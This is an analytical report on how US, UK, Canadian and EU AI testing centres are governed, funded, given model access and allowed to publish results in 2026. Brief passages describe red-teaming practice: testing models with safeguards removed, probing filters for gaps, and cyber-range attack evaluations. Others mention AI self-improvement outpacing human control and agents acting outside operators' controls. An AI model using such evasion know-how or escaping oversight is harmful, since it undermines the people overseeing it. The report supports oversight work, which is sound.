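A tester at CAISI formally reports to the centre's director, who reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary. An informal line to the president's advisers gives the tester a second set of bosses. If a formal superior wants a thorough test by December and an adviser wants a two-page summary tomorrow, the tester will probably write the summary. The adviser may also say what they hope it will show, in a phone call that leaves no record.

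Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, was more worried about secrecy. He thought the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter to be handled at the executive's discretion, sidelining consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. These critics can cite the removal of Burns and the halt in June to the centre's public reports.

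Others see the change as an opportunity, because a centre closer to the president could become more prominent and perhaps get more money. Independence doesn't guarantee that anyone with power will read a centre's findings. The events of the summer support this argument too, since CAISI's place in the Commerce Department gave its tests little weight when the White House was deciding what to do about Mythos.

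Both readings could be correct, because the president's advisers may both pay more attention to the centre and put more pressure on it. So far there is more evidence of control. The White House reportedly removed one director, and in November the centre still had its old appropriation, no permanent head and no new public reports. But nobody has reported that the White House changed a test result.

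The White House also has promotional aims, though they are less settled than Commerce's. Trump first relied on two venture capitalists, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who both left their posts in 2026. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. According to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and its task is to make sure America continues to lead the world in AI. It reports to Trump and Wiles. Reuters observed in July that the president's statements and policies on AI appeared to change from week to week. Staff who report to his advisers may find it hard to guess which answer the advisers want. This gives staff a little protection against pressure for a particular answer,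 but it could also make them cautious about giving any.

### What "independent" means for CAISSI

The Associated Press calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". CAISI isn't independent in the usual legal sense, because an independent agency in the United States is generally one outside the cabinet departments, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress has often given the heads of such agencies fixed terms. The AP may mean only that CAISI is a distinct unit, or that no company controls it.

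CAISI is two levels down inside the Department of Commerce. Its duties come from a statement by the commerce secretary, and no law sets its director's term or limits the reasons for dismissing him. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to another department, partly because Commerce's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" could conflict with the centre's work on safety.

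The centre has some practical independence. It can draw on NIST's long reputation for careful measurement, and its scientists would presumably notice if someone rewrote their results. But these protections depend on people being willing to complain or resign, which is harder when the centre has no director.

### The British institute and the prime minister

UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISSI. It began as a directorate of DSIT, an internal division whose priorities ministers could change without a new law. Ministers then announced its move to the Cabinet Office, but four months later, at the end of November, the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed it in DSIT. Either the transfer was unfinished or the website was out of date. Both DSIT and the Cabinet Office have promotional aims.

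Like the American centre, the institute has close links to the head of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. She can take a worrying result straight to Downing Street without first persuading a department that is trying to attract investment, though she also works for a politician who has announcements to make. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

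Closeness to the leader counts as a strength in London but a threat in Washington, which is slightly odd. However, Leung's second job is public, whereas the American arrangement came to light through anonymous former officials, and Britain has had no dismissals comparable to the Burns affair. These differences suggest that a short reporting line is dangerous mainly when the leader has shown that he will dismiss people over it.

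The line led to a public warning in November 2026. The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the 29th. His office published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day, within a few hours of his discussing it with a committee of MPs.

The letter concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought this "a lot closer in recent months". They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm. They also wrote that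 existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

A government that only wanted to sell AI would not ask its testers to write such a letter. The letter also seems to have influenced Burnham. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, recalled that AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd, also quoted there, thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to make him truly worried about it. The American centre had no comparable influence in June, when the administration was deciding whether to block a model.

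However, the warning was also useful to Burnham. 10 Downing Street's press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he asked the institute to publish the letter, and sets out his plan for an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The passages that he and the press quoted are about AI in general. Ministers can publish a general warning more easily than a finding that one company's new model is unsafe, especially if they are asking that company to invest in Britain. The letter is good evidence that the directors can give the prime minister bad news, but weaker evidence that they could publish bad news he wanted to keep quiet.

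In the same press release, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". He also offered AI companies the institute's expertise in independent evaluation. Britain's prime minister is now responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks, though the institute's own mission is still about risk.

### Budgets and staff

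The British government announced its latest increase in the institute's funding, an additional £120 million, on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Part of the government's justification was that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. In this case, ministers' wish to promote AI for economic growth helped the testers get more money, but there is a risk that a future minister will ask how much growth the money produced.

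10 Downing Street gives a figure of £500 million, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. These sums also cover AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so they are not the institute's budget. The £120 million is presumably part of the £500 million.

Published comparisons of the American and British centres' budgets differ almost entirely because they count the American centre's funding differently. Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. Earlier that year, Transformer put the American centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Associated Press counts only the centre's $10 million annual allocation. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology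 Modernization Fund, a federal programme for upgrading government technology. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and a little under $90 million.

Neither figure seems to include the new British money. Transformer published its figure before the announcement, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story from 30 November, repeats the one-eighth figure. AFP gives no period for the £120 million. If ministers spread it over four years, it would add roughly $40 million a year and give the British institute about twelve times the American centre's regular funding.

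Congress has a large say in the American centre's budget, along with Commerce. In June, members of the House science committee tried to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It is uncomfortable for a tester to need a developer's help in getting its budget, though OpenAI may well want a competent federal tester, and its support doesn't make the request a bad one.

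The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, by Transformer's count. Given the funding ratio, the British institute has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on computing power, outside research or higher salaries. Transformer also reports a widespread view that the American staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington.

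The difference in staff size may already be affecting results. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Developers decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified form. But an institute with three times the staff would be expected to find more, even without political interference.

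### Canada's mixed arrangement

Canada's institute has a host much like Commerce, but the government directs only the National Research Council's share of the research, not the share done outside government. A minister can tell the council what to study and can replace the officials who run the institute. The minister can't dismiss university professors for publishing unwelcome results, and professors' careers depend on publishing. The government can still influence them through funding, by declining to support their next project or by choosing topics that are unlikely to embarrass anyone, but this pressure is slower and weaker than the kind that removed Burns.

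Professors are less likely than government scientists to have security clearances, and companies may hesitate to give professors unreleased models. The researchers with the most freedom to publish will therefore probably do few of the tests that governments set up these centres to run.

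## How the centres get access to models

Even a well-funded and well-staffed centre can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. No law in Britain or the United States gives the centres a right to this access, so they rely on voluntary agreements. Developers sign these agreements because they expect something in return, and they can withdraw from them. The EU AI Office has had the legal power to demand access only since August 2026.

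### A voluntary agreement, step by step

In the United States, the testing centre makes its own agreements with developers. In Britain, the technology secretary has signed memoranda of understanding with companies, and UK AISI has research partnerships with the same companies. These memoranda set out what both sides intend to do, but neither side can normally sue the other for not doing it.

The developer then supplies a model, often before release and often in a form the public never sees. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because refusals hide what a model can do. They can use them to measure the model's knowledge of toxins directly, then attack the finished product to see how much of that knowledge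 they can extract.

Developers also supply technical help. A tester who knows how a filter decides what to block can look for gaps in it instead of guessing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with both governments' testers and gave them deep access to their systems (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). Google DeepMind promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

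In return, the centre tells the developer which attacks worked, and the developer decides what to fix before release. CAISI also brings in specialists from other agencies, so a company can get advice from people who know things about weapons that private auditors don't. The company benefits from this help, which is probably the best reason to expect the arrangement to last.

Developers don't want competitors to learn about their next products, and the government doesn't want anyone to learn what its weapons scientists know. The American agreements therefore allow testing in classified environments. Publishing the details of a successful attack before the developer has fixed the weakness would also help criminals. These are sound reasons for confidentiality, but it can also be used to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

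Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months, and those with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date. None of them is legally binding, so any of the three companies could stop sharing models at any time. UK AISI could still test the public versions as a customer, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five companies as all the major frontier labs, although that omits Meta. By then CAISI had completed more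 than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

NIST attributed the renegotiation to Howard Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, so the centre's new mandate now affects the terms on which it gets models. One stated purpose of the agreements is now to understand the state of international AI competition, which may improve part of the testing. To measure how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones, officials have to get the best performance out of both. The comparison gives them no similar reason to look for flaws in the American models' safeguards.

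Under its agreement, Microsoft also helps design evaluations. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, this work includes developing shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing risks. Shared methods make results easier to reproduce, and Microsoft's security researchers know a lot about attacking models. But a company that helps write a test knows what will be on it and could, perhaps unintentionally, prepare its next model for it.

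Anthropic's case suggests that these arrangements can survive a serious dispute and do not depend on general goodwill between a developer and the government. The company renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was fighting the Pentagon in two lawsuits over the supply-chain designation. Anthropic may have stayed because it cared more about the testing, or because it thought that leaving would make the dispute worse.

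The other companies also had self-interested reasons to sign, since a voluntary agreement looks more attractive when the alternative is a compulsory one. Since at least the spring, the administration had been considering government review of models before release, and officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

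### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and it made the review voluntary. It sets up a second route to unreleased models, alongside CAISI's agreements, for models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
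2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests with a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether the model meets it, after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
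4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A developer with a covered model ready on 1 March could give it to the government that day, to a few banks and power companies from 31 March, and to everyone else whenever it chose. The definition of a covered frontier model includes only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The government would have to learn about that model through CAISI's agreements.

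An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A team with only two weeks for elicitation is more likely to underestimate what the model can do.

The order never mentions CAISI. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and BGR notes that the May draft left the department out of the consultation chain. This has one clear advantage for the dual mandate, which is that the official who classifies a model is further from promotion than anyone at Commerce, since the NSA has no duty to help AI companies sell anything. The order as a whole is less neutral, since it makes it US policy to promote AI innovation and security together. The NSA also has its own interest in models that are good at hacking, because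 it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. In mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework that the order called for (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

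The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under export-control law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* traces the June block to a letter Lutnick signed, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use Mythos or Fable. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

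That same day, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework. No law required it to agree, but the government had just taken a competitor's best products off the market, so its cooperation is poor evidence of goodwill. The secretary who signed the letter also heads the department that houses CAISI, so an American developer that refuses CAISI access has to consider what else the department might do, even if nobody at CAISI would threaten it.

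### The British memoranda

Britain has no comparable leverage over the developers, and it wants more from them. Its documents with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover both cooperation with UK AISI and plans to spread AI or develop the economy. The announcement of its partnership with Microsoft contains no such plans.

| Developer | Date | Public services | Growth and investment | UK AISI's part |
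|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Online government information and services | Start-ups, science, supply chains | Continued research on capabilities and risks |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Use across government | Economic growth, infrastructure, AI Growth Zones | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gemini for government and schools | Science, automated laboratories | Priority technical access and joint research |
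| Microsoft | 2026 | None named | None named | Research on evaluations, safeguards and effects on users |

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about opportunities. Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it the day before DSIT published it. It devotes one paragraph to UK AISI, and states that the purpose of reducing risks is to enable "the significant AI opportunities". It therefore treats testing as a step towards adoption, much as the institute's founding paper does.

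OpenAI's version goes further. The first aim in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is to accelerate economic growth. The company might take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres, and help find uses for its models in justice, defence and education. UK AISI appears in the last of four sections, where most of the commitments are things the collaboration "may include". The government was already using OpenAI's technology. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments to turbocharge* describes Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that sorts public responses to government consultations.

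Only Google DeepMind promised access to its models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It also said it would explore a version of Gemini for government departments, seek to develop another based on England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools.

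This memorandum is the only one of the three that deals explicitly with conflicts of interest. Under its terms, signing will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in competitions for government business, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future procurement. These clauses sensibly protect Google's competitors, but they cover buying, not testing. If UK AISI found that a new Gemini model gave dangerous answers to teenagers in long conversations while another part of government was preparing to offer it to schools, the memorandum has no rule on who must be told or whether the schools project has to wait.

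By contrast, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes only research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. This shows that a large company will cooperate with the institute without a growth plan as part of the agreement. Microsoft still has commercial interests in Britain, where public bodies have bought its software for decades.

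Combining the two aims in one document gives each side a reason to accommodate the other. A minister who hopes that OpenAI will invest in a data centre has a reason to keep the company happy, and may ask whether an unwelcome test result can be delayed if it arrives in the week the investment is announced. But the company also wants things from the minister, such as government customers and a site with enough electricity, so it has a reason to keep supplying models to government testers even when their findings are critical. Which side gives way presumably depends on who needs the other more, and Britain has few frontier developers to choose from.

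Some developers also help fund work that the institute leads. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of a fund worth over £27 million, and Microsoft has also contributed, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, so the money supports alignment research rather than the institute's tests of OpenAI's models. Even so, if the institute falls out with OpenAI, it could lose this funding as well as access to the company's models.

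The agreement between the two governments also mixes testing with promoting innovation. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* lists cooperation between CAISI and UK AISI alongside exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. It gives the two centres a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". UK AISI's own mission includes no such duty, but the British government has accepted the phrase in an agreement with the country whose companies supply most of the models.

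### The interruption of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

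Earlier in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already written to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which the company was offering only to a set of American organisations. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The interruption was therefore partial, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

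On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release after all. NDTV Profit reported that he had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is probably just the time between two news reports, since Politico's story appeared exactly 17 days before a Telegraph report of the reversal on 11 October. The institute was without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because it didn't have that model even before Politico's story. It may have lost access to other models for a shorter time, or not at all.

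There is also less evidence that access has fully returned than the announcement suggests. According to The Indian Express, the only new model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request was to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan was careful about the future, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

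Nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer withheld a model because it disliked British findings. The US government caused the trouble, so British testers now depend on the goodwill of both the company and its government. The memoranda offer little protection against action by that government. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, made its promise through Google LLC of Mountain View, California, where American export controls apply.

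The episode also gives some support to the dual mandate. Narayan could raise the matter in meetings where the two countries were discussing technology and investment, which a purely scientific institute would not have attended. If this is how access returned, Britain's work promoting trade and investment helped its testing. Ministers may also have owed a favour in return, though no report mentions a concession.

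### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission, by contrast, can compel providers to give it access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk. Access can be through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses can face the same fines as one that breaks the act's other rules.

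This power has limits that the voluntary agreements don't have. The AI Office has to give a legal basis and reasons for its request, so it can't request access just to explore. The act also mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market. A company can therefore probably delay a compulsory European test by launching later in Europe, whereas a British tester may have the model weeks before its release.

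Such a law would not have fully protected Britain in September either. The AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe, but not the US government. If the US government forbade Anthropic to show a model to foreigners, the company could comply with both the order and the Act by keeping the model out of Europe. The law would still help, because losing European sales would give the company a reason to argue against the order. Under a voluntary agreement, it loses much less by staying silent.

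### Whether goodwill softens findings

A tester who depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. She may drop a test that the company calls unfair, agree to give it another two weeks to respond, or write "some weaknesses" instead of "serious weaknesses", though she is unlikely to falsify a score. Since UK AISI can't compel anyone to share a model, its staff face this incentive with every developer. Google DeepMind's planned joint publications with the institute add a milder version of the same problem, because it is awkward to criticise a co-author's product.

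None of the published accounts of the American and British arrangements describes a developer ending access after a harsh result, and Anthropic kept its American agreement in much worse circumstances. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But these findings are a weak test of whether harsh results put access at risk, since they mostly help developers, who hear about the flaws privately and can fix them before launch. A stronger test would be a flaw that a developer can't or won't fix in a product it intends to sell anyway, but outsiders rarely learn how a centre has handled such a flaw.

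The main argument for goodwill is that it gets testers more than a legal order would. Developers have given CAISI models without safeguards, and have given both centres details of how their safeguards work. An official with legal powers could demand some of the same things, but she would have to know that they existed. If she asked only for "the model", she would probably get the version with safeguards. A reluctant company can also hand over only what she asked for, on the last permitted day, with nobody available to explain it.

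This argument is convincing about the depth of access testers need, but less convincing about whether that access should be voluntary or compulsory. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model, because the European power is too new. The American agreements aren't a clear example of voluntary access, since developers signed or renewed them while officials were considering mandatory review. Companies may cooperate most fully when they know the government could compel them, in which case a legal power would be useful even if the government never used it.

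If the AI Office and UK AISI test the same models over the next few years, it will be possible to compare them fairly. If the AI Office keeps finding serious faults that UK AISI had the means to find but didn't report, UK AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill would be a likely explanation. If UK AISI finds more, deeper access probably matters more than legal independence. The comparison would require both centres to disclose what they found.

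## How a test result becomes public, or does not

Outsiders can compare centres only by the results that become public. Developers and officials can delay, narrow or stop a result at several points before then, and most of their decisions leave no public record. The clearest American case came in June 2026, when the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The officials who asked for this wanted to give security more weight, so the decision was not simply a government protecting its AI industry.

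### From choosing a test to publishing it

A team that wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network without human help has to define the question, choose the tasks and decide which models to include. In January 2026, CAISI published draft advice on these choices for evaluations that use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. The centre wants evaluators to begin by writing down what they are trying to measure and how people will use the results, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). It also warns that benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers.

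An unwelcome finding is easiest to avoid when the centre is deciding what to test. If an official asks the team to leave hospital networks until next year and test programming instead, the team never produces a result that could be suppressed or a draft that could leak. A written objective gives some protection because colleagues can see when somebody changes it, but outsiders can see the change only if the centre publishes both versions.

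The team then has to get the model to perform at its full ability. The developer has the most influence at this stage because it decides which version the team receives, when, and with how much technical help. Some of the hardest tests also need a lot of computing time. UK AISI, for instance, uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. A model may fail one only because the testers ran out of computing time. They could truthfully report that it did not complete the attack, but that result would not mean that a hospital, for example, was any safer.

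Scoring is less open to outside pressure, but it takes more judgement than readers might assume from a percentage. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a NIST publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, an estimate of its performance across the larger population of similar questions.

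If the model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 70%. That figure is exact if the model gives the same answers every time. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, it has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, provided the questions are a random sample. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 64% to 76%.

Now suppose the centre's threshold for concern is 75%. The tester can write that the model scored below the threshold, or that she can't rule out that its true ability exceeds it. Both statements are accurate, but a developer about to launch the model will prefer the first. NIST recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which can estimate the chance of a correct answer from the AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This can measure the uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator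 specifies the statistical model correctly, but someone must still choose which of the two statements to write.

The developer usually hears about a serious flaw before the public does, because it has to fix the flaw. Early notice also lets the developer catch the testers' mistakes, such as running a test with the wrong settings. But it also gives the developer a chance to ask for another fortnight, object that the finding applies to an older version, or argue that a paragraph reveals a trade secret. The developer probably can't veto a government report outright unless its agreement gives it that right.

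Finally, the centre's director, the host department and the security agencies may all want to read the text, and any of them can ask for cuts. For the most sensitive American cyber tests, the June executive order lets the NSA's director decide when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House. The NSA's director can therefore withhold a result even from the specialists best able to check it.

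The published result may be a full report, such as CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a short post on the centre's website, or a few lines in the document that a developer publishes alongside its model. Developers have the most control over those lines because they choose which of the centre's findings to include.

### What UK AISI publishes about its partners

UK AISI publishes some test results that name its partners' models. In 2026 these included a cyber-range test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra involving a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through a trusted supplier or piece of software. Both companies have signed memoranda with the British government, so the institute was reporting on the products of companies that ministers want to keep on good terms with.

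The UK AI Security Institute also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. It tested particular cyber skills with short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and used cyber ranges to test whether a model could sustain a whole attack by itself. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model in cyber when it was released. According to the institute, they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

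This must have been unwelcome to the institute's partners, because a company that charges for a closed model doesn't want a government telling its customers that a free alternative is about half a year behind. It is awkward for ministers too, because a partner's safeguards protect the public for only a few months if criminals can then download a similar model without them.

In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and compared it with leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. A full exploit means that the model could run code of its choice on the target.

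The American figure will worry a hospital's head of security, but it can also help sell the model, since a model that is good at exploiting flaws is probably also good at finding them for defenders. A published capability score is therefore weaker evidence of a tester's independence than it seems. A centre's report that a partner had decided to release a model despite failed safeguards would be stronger evidence, because no company would want that publicised.

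The British publications still show that a centre with no legal powers can publish findings its partners would probably not have chosen to make public, and keep working with those partners.

Published results don't show what went unpublished. If a centre finds ten serious flaws in its partners' models in a year and publishes six, the six critical reports could make it look fearless even if the other four flaws were the worst. Knowing how many tests a centre has run helps only a little. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 doesn't indicate whether the unpublished ones were more or less alarming than the published ones.

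UK AISI's study of open-weight models cites results from internal tests in 2025, so some of the institute's results seem to stay unpublished for months. The delay need not be suspicious, since most laboratories have unfinished papers. In the same study, the institute announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public. Announcements like this make selective publication harder, because outsiders can notice if the result never appears.

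### The American halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models. The officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was to stop while the administration implemented the executive order Trump had signed the week before. It could still test models and work with other agencies.

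This account comes from anonymous sources, who also described a dispute over responsibility for evaluations. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations, and that the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued for giving security more weight. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

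In May, White House officials had CAISI take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order, according to the Journal's sources. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the material without explanation. The removal concealed which companies had agreed to testing, a smaller restriction than the June instruction, which applied to the test findings.

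The halt to CAISI's reports is the best-documented American case of a centre being stopped from reporting publicly. It supports a worry about political control more than the usual worry among critics of the dual mandate, that a government will bury bad results to help AI companies. OpenAI was talking to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and the people who stopped the reports cared more about security than most of their colleagues did. David Sacks, the adviser closest to the critics' idea of a promoter, had warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of models, but the Journal didn't report that he had asked for the halt.

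However, OpenAI's support for CAISI doesn't show that the centre is a tough tester. The company may value good testing, or it may prefer a small civilian office it knows well to a spy agency that could delay a launch. Analysts told the Journal that the order could disrupt companies' release plans if national-security officials judged their models too risky.

In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement, and he defended publication mostly on grounds of American competitiveness, the promotional side of CAISI's mandate. He wrote that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Kratsios doesn't seem to have wanted to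 shut the centre, since he told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026).

Democrats asked for an explanation too. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, gave the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, until 1 September to justify the halt. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, so the centre had apparently narrowed what it did publish. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that Lutnick's department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, not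 CAISI in particular.

### What stopped and what continued

In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is too broad. The centre released at least five things after the Journal's report, some of them with partners:

- **July 2026:** the assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI completed on the 8th.
- **July 2026:** the joint assessment of Kimi K3.
- **16 October 2026:** guidance, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, on incidents in which AI agents act outside their operators' controls.
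- **Autumn 2026:** a benchmark called DualChem.
- **24 November 2026:** a draft method for measuring how much AI improves people's performance, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public can comment until 22 February.

The centre therefore kept publishing guidance and methods, and its assessments of Chinese models resumed within weeks. But it has published no new assessments focused on American developers' models. The centre used to take part in such work, since NIST lists a joint test with the British institute among its earlier releases. Outsiders don't know how many assessments of American models it would have published in 2026 without the halt.

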